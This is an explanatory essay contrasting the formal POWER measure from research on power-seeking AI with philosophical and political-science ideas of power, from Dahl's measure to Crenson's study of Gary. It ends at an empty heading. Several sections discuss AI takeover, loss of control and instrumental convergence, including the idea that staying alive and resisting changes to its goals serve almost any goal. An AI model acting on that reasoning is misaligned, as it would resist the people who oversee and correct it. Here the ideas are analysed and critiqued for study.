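# Power as the ability to achieve goals and power over other people: the formal measure POWER compared with political, economic and social power

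## Two things people mean by power

The word "power" can mean an agent's ability to bring about outcomes or its control over another agent, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. They often occur together, because a person who commands others can usually get more done, and most of the time nobody needs to say which they mean. The distinction matters more in research on artificial intelligence (AI), because the best-known theorems about power concern ability, while people usually describe the outcome they fear, losing control to machines, in terms of who controls whom.

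People use "power" to mean both the ability to achieve goals and control over other people, and someone can have a lot of one and little of the other. A hermit with good tools and forty acres, a week's walk from his nearest neighbour, can choose to build a boat, plant an orchard or write a book, but he controls nobody. A prison guard can do rather little for himself, because he works the same shifts every week and his pay leaves little over for his own projects. But he decides when sixty prisoners eat, whether they see the yard, and which of them loses a visit.

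The hermit has *power to*, the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they affect anyone else. The guard has *power over*, the ability to change what another person does, wants or can get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) makes a similar distinction and adds that theorists disagree about how fundamental it is. Some treat power over as a special case of power to, since imposing one's will on others is one of the things a person may be able to do. Others think the concepts are fundamentally different and that merging them is a mistake. The hermit is a useful example on either view, because nearly everything he can do involves no one else.

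*Domination* is narrower than power over. One person dominates another when he could interfere with them at will, and neither they nor any rule can check him. If the guard works from a rulebook, an inspector reads his log every evening, and prisoners can appeal, he still has power over them but can't use it as he likes. Without the rulebook, the inspector and the appeals, he dominates them, even in a year when he punishes nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), neorepublicans (political philosophers who treat domination as the chief political evil) hold that a slaver who leaves the enslaved alone still dominates them, because he could always change his mind.

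Power over other people can also be fairly benign. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who sets the training and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' own good. The coach has power over the players, but it would be strange to say that this disempowers them.

### The hermit as a Markov decision process

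"Ability to achieve goals" is vague until somebody defines what a goal is and how to score success. The formal work does this with a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of a decision-maker, called the *agent*, that moves between situations, called *states*, and collects a score as it goes. In each state the agent chooses from one or more *actions*, each of which either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is.

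The hermit can be in one of three states: at his cabin, in a clearing or at a lake. From the cabin he can stay put or walk to the clearing. From the clearing he can stay, go back to the cabin, or slide down a steep bank to the lake. He can't climb back up the bank, so at the lake his only action is to stay.

A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning a number to each state, which the agent collects for every time step it spends there. A hermit who loves fishing might get 1 at the cabin, 0 in the clearing and 3 at the lake. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "from the cabin go to the clearing, from the clearing go to the lake, at the lake stay".

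Later rewards count for less. How much less depends on the *discount rate*, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1: the model multiplies a reward by γ once for every step the agent has to wait. With γ at ½, a reward of 3 is worth 3 now, 1.5 after one step and 0.75 after two. (The name is a little misleading, since a *high* discount rate means a patient agent.)

If the fishing hermit stays in the cabin for good, he gets 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2. If he sets off for the lake, he gets 1 at the cabin, 0 in the clearing, and then 3 at every step after that. The 3s add up to 1.5 after discounting, so the total is 2.5. No policy does better, so 2.5 is the *optimal value* of the cabin for this reward function, which means the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect when it starts there. At γ = 0.2, the trip is worth 1.15 and staying is worth 1.25, so a less patient hermit with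 the same tastes never leaves. The two plans are equally good at γ = ⅓.

The word "expect" is there because actions can have uncertain results. If each attempt to get down the bank has only a 50% chance of success, and failure leaves the hermit in the clearing, the trip is worth exactly 2 at γ = ½, no more than staying in bed.

Optimal value depends on the goal as well as the place. Here are three hermits with different tastes, in the original version without the unreliable bank, with γ = ½.

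| What the hermit likes | Rewards at cabin, clearing, lake | Optimal value from the cabin | From the clearing | From the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 1, 0, 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 |
| His own bed | 3, 0, 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Sunshine | 1, 3, 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The lake is a very good starting place for the hermit who wants to fish and a bad one for the other two, who can't do better once they are there. The clearing never scores below 3, because every hermit can reach his favourite spot from it in at most one step.

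Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) set out to measure roughly that difference in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and their measure, POWER, scores a state by how well an agent could do from it on average across many reward functions. Their informal examples fit the hermit's situation. Money is power because it helps with many goals, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals are now harder to pursue. "Optimal" is an idealisation because it assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues treat this as a reasonable stand-in for a highly intelligent agent and leave real, trained systems to later work.

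An MDP also has only one decision-maker, so other people have to be modeled as part of the environment. In an MDP for the prison guard, the prisoners' obedience could be built into the results of his actions, just as the steep bank is built into the hermit's. The model would then show what the guard can get done by giving orders, but not what the prisoners could otherwise have done, because they have no goals or choices of their own in it.

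### Means that suit almost any goal

The three hermits disagree about where to live, but they would all like a sharp axe and two working legs. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain means, such as resources or survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the means usually thought to help with many different goals. The most obvious is staying alive, since a dead agent can't do much about any goal. Others include resources, information, better thinking, open options, and protection against having one's final goals changed. Turner and colleagues give the example of a video game, where a program that avoids dying on screen does better whether it aims to finish the game or just to see new things. Tarsney suggests that many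 or all of these means are forms of power, by which he means the ability to influence outcomes in the world. His thesis is therefore about power to achieve goals, not power over other people, since a resource such as an axe is useful even to someone who will never meet another human being.

The thesis is attractive because it would make it possible to predict the behavior of agents whose final goals nobody knows. But an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful for its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard statement of the thesis includes both usefulness and pursuit. Bostrom claims that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample.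 Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

This seems right, but the bank example shows only that an agent won't necessarily do what would be useful to it, not how any particular machine would behave. Thorstad's scruples are part of what he wants, and the two camps disagree in large part about whether an AI system would have anything like them. Tarsney's reconstruction of the worried camp's argument covers this with a separate premise, that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy a new system, that training has removed an unwanted tendency.

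### What "losing control" refers to

Turner and colleagues open their paper with the worry that power-seeking agents "might gain power over humans", but their proofs concern what the abstract calls "power over the environment". The hermit has this second kind of power over his forty acres because he can do many things with them.

The policy literature mostly discusses *loss of control*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar definition, which covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it.

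These are definitions in terms of power over, but the power in them belongs to people, who have it over machines and then lose it. That is still some way from machines having power over people. When the hermit left his village, the village lost its power over him, and he gained none over the village. An AI system outside anyone's control might resemble him. It might also resemble a guard whom nobody can dismiss, and both definitions fit either case. (Nor is the hermit automatically harmless. If he dams the stream, the village downstream goes dry without his ever giving an order.)

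Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length often don't define control. They propose defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is much closer to "power to" than to "power over". Their example is a farmer who controls his fields and has a great harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook. On this account, people can lose two different things: control of AI systems and the ability to get what they want from the world. Writers often imply that losing one leads to losing the other, without making clear how. Enough disruption would cause the second loss even if no machine gained control of anything.

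The proposed definition is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that, under it, loss of control has been possible for a long time and does not require anything close to superintelligence. This makes the term less useful for identifying the scenario that alarms people most, in which AI systems take over.

For that scenario Bales offers a finer vocabulary. He separates three ways in which an AI takeover could disempower people:

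- *Domination*, which for Bales means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. What people lose is their freedom from domination.
- *Incapacitation*, where people lose ability, in particular the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build a good life.
- *Disenfranchisement*, where humanity loses its share of influence over the direction of civilisation.

An AI system can have power over people without making them less able to achieve their goals. One that grew rich and hired people at good wages would have some power over them, but might leave them better able to live as they wish. People might also still live comfortably from day to day in a civilisation controlled entirely by machines.

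Bales uses the distinction between power to and domination to show that one argument about AI is invalid because it uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that AI systems will tend to gain power, and that when one party gains power another loses it, so people will lose power. The first premise rests on instrumental convergence and concerns power to. The second is true of domination, which always involves someone being dominated, but not of power to, which one agent can gain without anyone else losing any.

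Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion about the theorems themselves. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent gains power when it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

Neither philosopher takes this to show that AI systems are safe. Bales thinks other arguments would be better. One would show that AI systems are likely to dominate people, perhaps because human labour is useful to them or human interference is a threat. Another would show that the way they acquire or use their abilities would harm people, for instance by taking resources that people need. Both depend on facts about how AI systems and people would interact, which a model with one agent leaves out.

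## POWER: how well an agent could do across many goals

Optimal value measures how good a place is for one goal, so the obvious way to score a place for many goals is to average its optimal values. Suppose an onlooker knows that the hermit likes either fishing, his own bed or sunshine, and thinks the three equally likely. If γ is ½, the average optimal value is about 4.17 for the cabin, 4 for the clearing and 2.67 for the lake.

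That ranking looks wrong. From the clearing, any of the hermits can be in his favourite spot by the next step, while the fisherman needs two steps from the cabin. The cabin comes out ahead only because starting there gives the hermits rewards of 1, 3 and 1, compared with 0, 0 and 3 in the clearing. They get these rewards whatever they do next, so Turner and colleagues subtract the reward of the starting state. That leaves 2.5 for the cabin, 3 for the clearing and 1.33 for the lake.

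The totals also depend heavily on patience. A reward of 3 at every step from now on is worth 6 at γ = ½, 30 at γ = 0.9 and 300 at γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. To fix this, Turner and colleagues multiply by (1 − γ)/γ. A reward of 3 at every step, starting with the next one, is worth 3γ/(1 − γ), and the multiplication turns that back into 3. (At γ = ½ the factor is 1, so the hermits' figures stay as they are.) The full definition is:

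POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s for a reward function R, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. POWER is roughly the reward per step that an agent can expect, from the next step onwards, if somebody picks its goal at random and it then acts optimally. The clearing's POWER of 3 is the highest possible with these three hermits. A state has this maximum POWER if the agent can reach every state from it in one step and stay in whichever it picks.

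### Random rewards

The three hermits are an arbitrary choice of population. In their main example, Turner and colleagues instead draw each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

A dead end then has POWER ½, because the agent gets the same reward forever and that reward averages ½. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either forever, it picks the one with the higher reward. The higher of two random rewards averages ⅔, so POWER is ⅔.

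The paper's intermediate case is a state where the agent can stay, with reward *a*, next to a state that it can visit but not stay in, with reward *b*. Staying gives *a* per step. Going back and forth gives *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* and so on, which after discounting and rescaling is (b + γa)/(1 + γ) per step. Going back and forth is better whenever *b* is larger than *a*, so the best the agent can do is (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ). On average that is (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. Being able to visit the second state every other step therefore raises the agent's average reward, but by less than being able to stay there would.

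A state with *n* holdable options, all one step away, has POWER n/(n + 1). This is the average of M, the highest of the *n* rewards. To see why, suppose we draw one more random number the same way as the rewards, uniformly between 0 and 1. For any given M, the extra number falls below M with probability M, so its overall probability of falling below M is the average of M. That overall probability is n/(n + 1), because all *n* + 1 numbers are equally likely to be the highest.

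Adding options has sharply diminishing returns. A second option adds 1/6, a third adds 1/12, and an eleventh adds 1/132. The same pattern holds for any independent rewards with a common distribution. A new option matters only when it beats all the old ones, which happens less often as the number of options grows.

A dead end has POWER ½ rather than 0 because an agent that can't do anything still gets the average reward. The absolute figures therefore mean little on their own, and Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average.

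In the hermit's valley, with uniform random rewards, the clearing has POWER ¾, the lake ½ and the cabin about 0.70 at γ = ½. The cabin has slightly less than the clearing because the lake is two steps away, and the difference is smaller for a more patient hermit. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, adds that if every state can reach every other, POWER is the same everywhere at γ = 1.

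POWER differs from the everyday idea of power in that a perfectly patient agent who is poor but sure to be able to get rich has as much POWER as one who is already rich. Only steps that the agent can't undo change its POWER. At lower γ, waiting reduces POWER. By Turner's formula for delays, a state five forced steps away from one with POWER ¾ has a POWER of about 0.65 at γ = 0.9.

### More options, for "most" goals

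In the central result about POWER, Turner and colleagues prove that a state with at least as many options as another also has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, at every discount rate. An option here is a whole future, recorded as how often the agent would be in each state under a given policy, with later visits counting for less. One state has at least as many options as another if, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, every future available from the second is also available from the first. Futures that are never uniquely best for any reward function don't need a match.

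"Most" has a technical meaning here. Take any distribution of reward functions, or a single reward function, and shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way. The theorem guarantees that at least as many shuffles give the richer state more POWER as give it less.

The cabin offers more options than the lake because a hermit can stay in either place but can leave only the cabin. Here are the six ways of shuffling the fishing hermit's rewards, with γ = ½.

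| Rewards at cabin, clearing, lake | POWER of cabin | POWER of lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |

The cabin has more POWER than the lake in four shuffles, and the lake has more in two. The proof pairs shuffles by swapping the rewards of the lake and the cabin. Whenever the lake has more POWER, the swap gives a shuffle in which the cabin has more, so the lake can never have more in over half of the shuffles. In this case, the cabin also has more in the last two rows because it is next to the clearing.

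If all the rewards are independent and have the same distribution, shuffling changes nothing, and the state with more options has at least as much POWER. Otherwise, the result is a count of shuffles, each given equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad stresses this point, arguing that we can learn little about how any actual agent will behave from facts about shuffled goals.

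POWER depends heavily on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be in the dead end, then the dead end has maximal POWER. POWER also depends on the scale of each goal's rewards. If we multiply all the fisherman's rewards by ten in the original example of the three hermits, he makes the same choices as before, but the lake's POWER rises from 1.33 to 10.33 and the cabin's only from 2.5 to 7, so the lake now has more POWER than the cabin. Somebody has to decide how much a keen fisherman's success counts relative to a sunbather's, because the hermits' behavior doesn't determine it.

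The results also depend on how the modeller describes the world. Turner and colleagues apply a related theorem to the video game Pac-Man. They show that an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will tend to avoid being eaten by a ghost, because being eaten leads to a single game-over screen, while avoiding it keeps thousands of other end states reachable. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen if the game always ended on the same screen, whatever the score. Turner agreed that the argument would then fail for such agents, even though the only change is that the final screen no longer shows the score.

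### When POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that optimal policies don't always seek POWER. Turner gave an informal example in the interview. Suppose you can teleport anywhere on earth except one spot, and you could spend one time step on an upgrade that lets you reach that spot too. The upgrade increases your power a little, but unless you want to go to that spot, it only delays you.

The formal version uses uniform random rewards and γ = 1. One move leads to a state with POWER ¾ and another to a state with POWER ⅔, but the first move is optimal with a probability of only ⅓. POWER is an average, so large gains on a few goals can outweigh small losses on many. The probability that a move is optimal doesn't reflect the size of those gains and losses.

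We therefore need a further condition to conclude that an agent will probably move toward states with more options. If the agent cares only about long-run average reward, it is enough that it chooses between two branches that lead to separate sets of end states, and that one set contains a relabelled copy of the other. The branch with the larger set then tends to be optimal and to have more POWER.

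All of this assumes optimal policies, though Turner later extended the results on power-seeking to many other decision-making procedures. Assuming optimality can also overstate an agent's power. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, a maze of actions leads to five end states, two of which are very hard to find. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has POWER ½. This rises to ¾ when it can find three of the end states and ⅚ when it can find all five. An agent can therefore gain power in this sense by learning, without moving anywhere or acquiring anything.

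### Menus, counts and bits

The general idea behind POWER is much older than the formula. Turner and colleagues take it from what philosophers call the *dispositional* view of power, citing Faridun Sattarov's book *Power and Technology* (2019). A disposition is a property that a thing has even when nothing brings it out. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, and the hermit in the clearing has the power to fish even if he never goes near the lake.

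Economists had nearly the same mathematics four decades earlier. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone with a preference for flexibility never ranks a menu below a smaller menu it contains, and may rank two menus combined above either one alone. For example, suppose a diner booking a table for next week is equally likely to want fish or steak by then, and values the dish she wants at 10 and the other at 2. A fish restaurant or a steakhouse is worth 6 to her on average, but a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. If she already knew she would want fish, adding steak to the menu would make it no more valuable to her.

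Kreps's theorem represents such rankings as if the person were unsure of her own future tastes. In the form that the economist Sadowski gives, the value of a menu A is:

V(A) = Σ μ(s) × max u(x, s)

The sum runs over possible future tastes *s*, each with a weight μ(s), and the maximum is taken over the items *x* on the menu. If the menu is the set of futures available from a state and the tastes are reward functions, the sum is average optimal value.

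Kreps, however, started from a person's choices among menus and derived tastes and weights that would explain them, whereas Turner and colleagues start from a distribution that the modeller picks. Kreps's method can't recover unique tastes and weights, since halving the weight of a taste and doubling its utilities leaves every menu's value unchanged. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained uniqueness results by enriching the set of things the person can choose among. POWER has a similar problem, because two distributions that imply identical behavior for every goal can rank the same places differently, as the keen fisherman example shows.

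When an agent's actions have uncertain results, the menu it gets depends on how events turn out, so it is choosing among gambles over menus. Nehring (1999) studied such choices and showed that a preference for "more opportunities in expectation" characterises people who value each menu by the best they can expect to get from it.

Other economists tried to rank menus without considering tastes. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions for ranking menus by freedom of choice. All menus with one item offer equal freedom, a menu of two items offers more than either item alone, and adding the same new item to two menus never changes how they compare. Together, these harmless-sounding conditions imply that menus should be ranked only by how many items they have. For example, fish alone is equal to soup alone, so adding steak to both makes fish and steak equal to soup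 and steak. Steak alone is equal to pie alone, so adding soup to both makes soup and steak equal to soup and pie. Fish and steak are therefore equal to soup and pie, and the same reasoning applies to any two menus of the same length.

Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options, because three dreadful options don't give a person as much freedom as three excellent ones. The objection also applies to POWER with independent uniform rewards, because its value for n options, n/(n + 1), depends only on their number. A distribution that usually gives low rewards to the things people hate can avoid this problem, but it requires an account of what people value, which counting options was meant to do without.

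Researchers on artificial agents also use *empowerment*, a measure based on information theory. Christoph Salge and colleagues define it as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes *n* steps later. It measures how much the actions can determine the observations. In a world with discrete states and no chance events, it is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

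In the simplest case, where all the options are one step away and the agent can hold any of them, the three measures give the same ranking on different scales.

| Holdable options | Count | Empowerment, in bits | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.94 |

POWER and empowerment differ when timing matters. Empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon *n* and has no discount rate, and Turner and colleagues give an example where its value keeps changing as *n* alternates between odd and even. They also describe two environments with equal empowerment at every horizon, although the agent can choose an early state and a later state independently in only one of them. POWER differs between the two. The measures still seem to be related. Turner conjectures that, in worlds without chance events and with at least one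 inescapable state, a function of empowerment is a lower bound on POWER.

### Ranking power without a distribution

Since so much depends on the distribution of goals, it would be useful to compare power without choosing one. Tarsney attempts this with a different model. His agent works through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every outcome, and each position in the tree gives it a set of lotteries to pick from. Tarsney defines four ways in which position A can confer more power than position B:

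- *Inclusion*: A's set contains all of B's lotteries and some others.
- *Interiority*: B's set lies strictly inside A's, away from the edges, so A extends B in every direction.
- *Permuted inclusion*: inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes.
- *Permuted interiority*: interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes.

He then considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of goals, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. Under inclusion, the agent is more likely to choose A than B. Under interiority, it is practically certain to choose A, because there it can improve slightly on its favorite lottery in B by moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Under permuted interiority, it is again more likely to choose A.

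Permuted inclusion guarantees only that A is at least as likely as B to be chosen. In Tarsney's counterexample, B offers a single lottery with probabilities of ½, ⅓ and ⅙ for three outcomes. A offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of ⅓, ½ and ⅙ and the other with ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. If we swap the first two outcomes, B's lottery becomes one of A's, so A counts as more powerful. But anyone who prefers the first outcome to the second will choose B, and anyone with the opposite preference will choose A, so the two are equally likely to be chosen.

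The four orderings also leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, because for any ranking of all positions, there is some distribution of goals under which random agents don't lean towards the higher-ranked of two positions.

His proof can be illustrated with a hermit who has to resettle in one of ten villages, chosen by drawing a slip from a hat. He can either remove one village and draw from the other nine, or put in three slips for one village and one for each of the rest. If he would be happy anywhere except in one village, he should remove that village. He is then sure to be happy, whereas the extra slips would give him an 11 in 12 chance. If he would be happy in only one village, he should take the extra slips, which give him a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Whether the veto or the extra slips give more power therefore depends on whether people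 are mostly easy or hard to please.

Averaging over goals, as POWER does, gives an answer. If the hermit's liking for each village is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the extra slips are worth about 0.57 on average and the veto about 0.55. But the ranking depends on that distribution, and it would reverse for a population of hermits who are content with most villages. POWER can rank any two states because the modeller has assumed a distribution of goals, which Tarsney refuses to do. He thinks the resulting gaps in his ranking matter less for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

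### Useful by definition?

If a measure defines power as the ability to achieve goals, one can object that power is then useful by definition. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow raises this objection to one such definition, which says power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs. He agrees that this ability is worth having, but says that birthday candles are too if they cost nothing, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will go around collecting them.

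Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but not tautologies, and that they have consequences. For example, if A confers more power than B by interiority, any agent that isn't completely indifferent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for the chance to get A. He adds that the results cover several more specific claims. Survival confers at least as much power as death, because a dead agent has only one lottery available and a living one could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't shrink the set of lotteries, since the agent can always ignore it. With some idealisation, all-purpose resources such as money extend the set in every direction. Tarsney also notes that Gallow is concerned with power relative to the agent's particular ends, whereas his own orderings are defined without reference to those ends.

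The reply seems to answer the charge of triviality, and a similar one can be given for POWER. The clearing has more POWER than the lake, yet the fisherman is better off at the lake, where his optimal value is 6 instead of 3. The definition guarantees only that high POWER is useful on average across the whole distribution of goals. It doesn't guarantee that most goals favour moving towards high POWER, and the teleporter example shows that sometimes they don't.

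Gallow has a different objection to definitions based on the number of options, including Turner and colleagues': more options aren't always useful. They take longer to consider, and a person who has more of them than everybody else may find that the others resent it and start competing with him. POWER leaves out the time spent considering options, because its standard version assumes that the agent finds the best policy without spending time or effort, but the resentment and competition are harder to deal with.

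Like the guard's prisoners, they can enter an MDP only as part of the environment. If they would burn down the hermit's cabin once he owned too much, a modeller can include that in the same way as a risk of lightning. This would correctly lower the hermit's POWER.

Suppose one man opens his gate by pressing a button that runs a motor, and another has a gatekeeper who doesn't dare refuse to open his. If the gates work equally well, the two men face the same MDP and have the same POWER, while the gatekeeper has no POWER score.

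## Political power: changing behaviour, agendas and wants

A political scientist would probably say that, of the two men with gates, only the one with a gatekeeper has power, because in political science power usually takes at least two people. The sociologist Max Weber defined it, in the English version that the website Who Rules America quotes, as the chance that one or more people can carry out their will in a social action "even against the resistance of others" who take part in it. By that standard the hermit has hardly any power, since nobody is around to resist him.

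Power over someone doesn't require actual resistance. A gatekeeper who willingly opens the gate every morning is still in his employer's power if the employer would get his way despite a refusal. But when the gatekeeper never refuses, it is hard to know what would happen if he did, and political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to find out.

### A difference between two probabilities

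In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl tried to make the everyday idea of power measurable. His intuitive idea is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A policeman has power over drivers when he makes them turn at a junction where most traffic goes straight on. Dahl would not have power over drivers if he stood on a street corner and commanded them all to keep to the right, because they would do so anyway.

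His measure, M, follows directly:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

Here P is a probability, and A's action might be a request, a threat or a speech. Suppose a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a polite request from Dahl doesn't change that, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99% and M is 0.98. In another of Dahl's examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of voting to raise taxes if the president appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so M is 0.3.

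M can also be negative. If a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy always responds by going swimming when he would otherwise have stayed home, M is −1. Dahl admits that people don't ordinarily call this power, but he includes it because M measures how A's action changes B's behavior, whatever A intended.

A fuller description of A's power over B also includes A's resources (the *base*), how he uses them (the *means*) and which of B's actions he can affect (the *scope*). Dahl's base is his right to fail Jones, and his means is the threat to do so. The scope is Jones's holiday reading, and might not include what Jones eats for breakfast.

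This makes it hard to say who has more power overall. Dahl can get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town. The New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thinks the question of who has more power has no answer unless we treat the two groups and the two kinds of obedience as comparable, and whether we do depends on the purpose of the research.

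He adds two seemingly obvious conditions: A has to act before B responds, and there has to be some connection between A and B. The first is useful in practice for identifying who has power. If a company's president announces every new policy, but each one started with the head of sales, then the head of sales probably has the power over policy.

### Thirty-four senators

Dahl and two colleagues tried the idea out on the US Senate. They ranked the 34 senators who had served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954 by their influence on votes about foreign policy and about taxes and the economy.

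Ideally, the researchers would have known how often the Senate passed a bill when a given senator worked for it, worked against it or did nothing. Say the figures are 70%, 40% and 60%. His support then adds 0.1 to a bill's chance of passing and his opposition takes away 0.2. The total effect is 0.3, which is also 0.7 minus 0.4, so the 60% isn't needed. This was lucky, since nobody could have estimated it. There was no systematic record of what senators did before a vote, so the researchers had to treat the vote itself as a sign of what each senator had been working for, and a recorded vote is always for or against.

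In practice they compared senators in pairs. Senator George counted as more influential than Senator Knowland if the Senate passed bills more often when George was for them and Knowland against than the other way round. Of the 561 possible pairs, they tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for taxes. George ranked high on both, as nearly every seasoned observer would have expected. Senator Byrd, who had sat on the Finance Committee for years, ranked high on taxes and low on foreign policy.

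The method has a serious flaw, which Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. Suppose a senator takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. If he always guesses right, the Senate passes everything he votes for and defeats everything he votes against, so he gets the highest possible score. Intuitively, though, the Senate has power over him and he has none over it. A senator who copied George's votes would likewise rank as high as George.

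In principle, the score is easy to fix by counting the chameleon as doing nothing, but that takes observations of senators before the vote, which the researchers lacked. Dahl ends with an imaginary dialogue in which a sceptic proposes giving up on the concept because every study will measure something different. His theorist replies that a clear definition at least lets us see how each measure is defective. That seems right, since without the definition we wouldn't know that the chameleon's score was wrong.

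### Who won in New Haven

All this grew out of an argument about who ran America. As the social theorist Steven Lukes recounts in *Power* (2005), C. Wright Mills had argued in the 1950s that a small elite ran the country, and Floyd Hunter had found much the same in a large city he called Regional City. Hunter's study relied partly on reputation, asking local leaders which ten people from a list of forty they would choose to decide on a community project. Dahl objected that this lumped all issues together, since the leaders might have picked different people for schools than for taxes.

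In 1958 he proposed a stricter test for whether a ruling elite exists. A researcher should identify a definite group, find a fair sample of important decisions on which that group wanted something different from everyone else, and check whether it regularly won.

Dahl's book *Who Governs?* (1961) applied this approach to New Haven, Connecticut. He studied decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. For each decision, he worked out who had proposed the option the city adopted, who had vetoed somebody else's proposal and whose proposals had failed. He then counted the successes and defeats, and took the people with the largest share of the successes to be the most influential. Mostly, different people won in different areas, and Dahl found no single elite that dominated all three. He also thought that voters had indirect influence, because politicians had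 the next election in mind.

Political scientists call this picture *pluralist*. Some critics said the method was bound to produce it, but Lukes, himself a critic, disagrees. If one group had won every fight in New Haven, Dahl's tables would have shown it.

### What never comes to a vote

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz object that studying decisions does not reveal the conflicts that never took place. They agree that A has power when he takes part in decisions that affect B, but they think he also has power when he reinforces values, customs or procedures that confine public debate to matters harmless to him. They connect this to what the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called the "mobilization of bias", meaning that any way of organising politics lets some conflicts in and keeps others out.

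Bachrach and Baratz later defined a *nondecision* as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. In their Baltimore study, the mayor and business leaders made appointments and set up task forces that kept the demands of black residents from becoming threatening political issues. Lukes criticises the study for focusing on particular decisions by particular people, with little about the institutions that had long kept black residents from even trying to enter city politics.

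He prefers Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compares two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. Gary and East Chicago were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago acted on air pollution in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributes the difference to US Steel, which had built Gary and dominated it, while East Chicago had several steel companies. For a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue, because people anticipated how the company would react. When activists did raise it, executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible and do nothing, and one activist later wished there had been a fight.

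Dahl's M is awkward to apply here, because it compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A doesn't, and US Steel mostly didn't act. We want to compare Gary with an imaginary Gary that has no dominant company. East Chicago is a fairly good substitute, but it lacked Gary's strong party organisation, so we can't tell from these two cities how much of the delay was due to US Steel. Crenson therefore also looked at interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended to make less progress as an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

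### Shaping what people want

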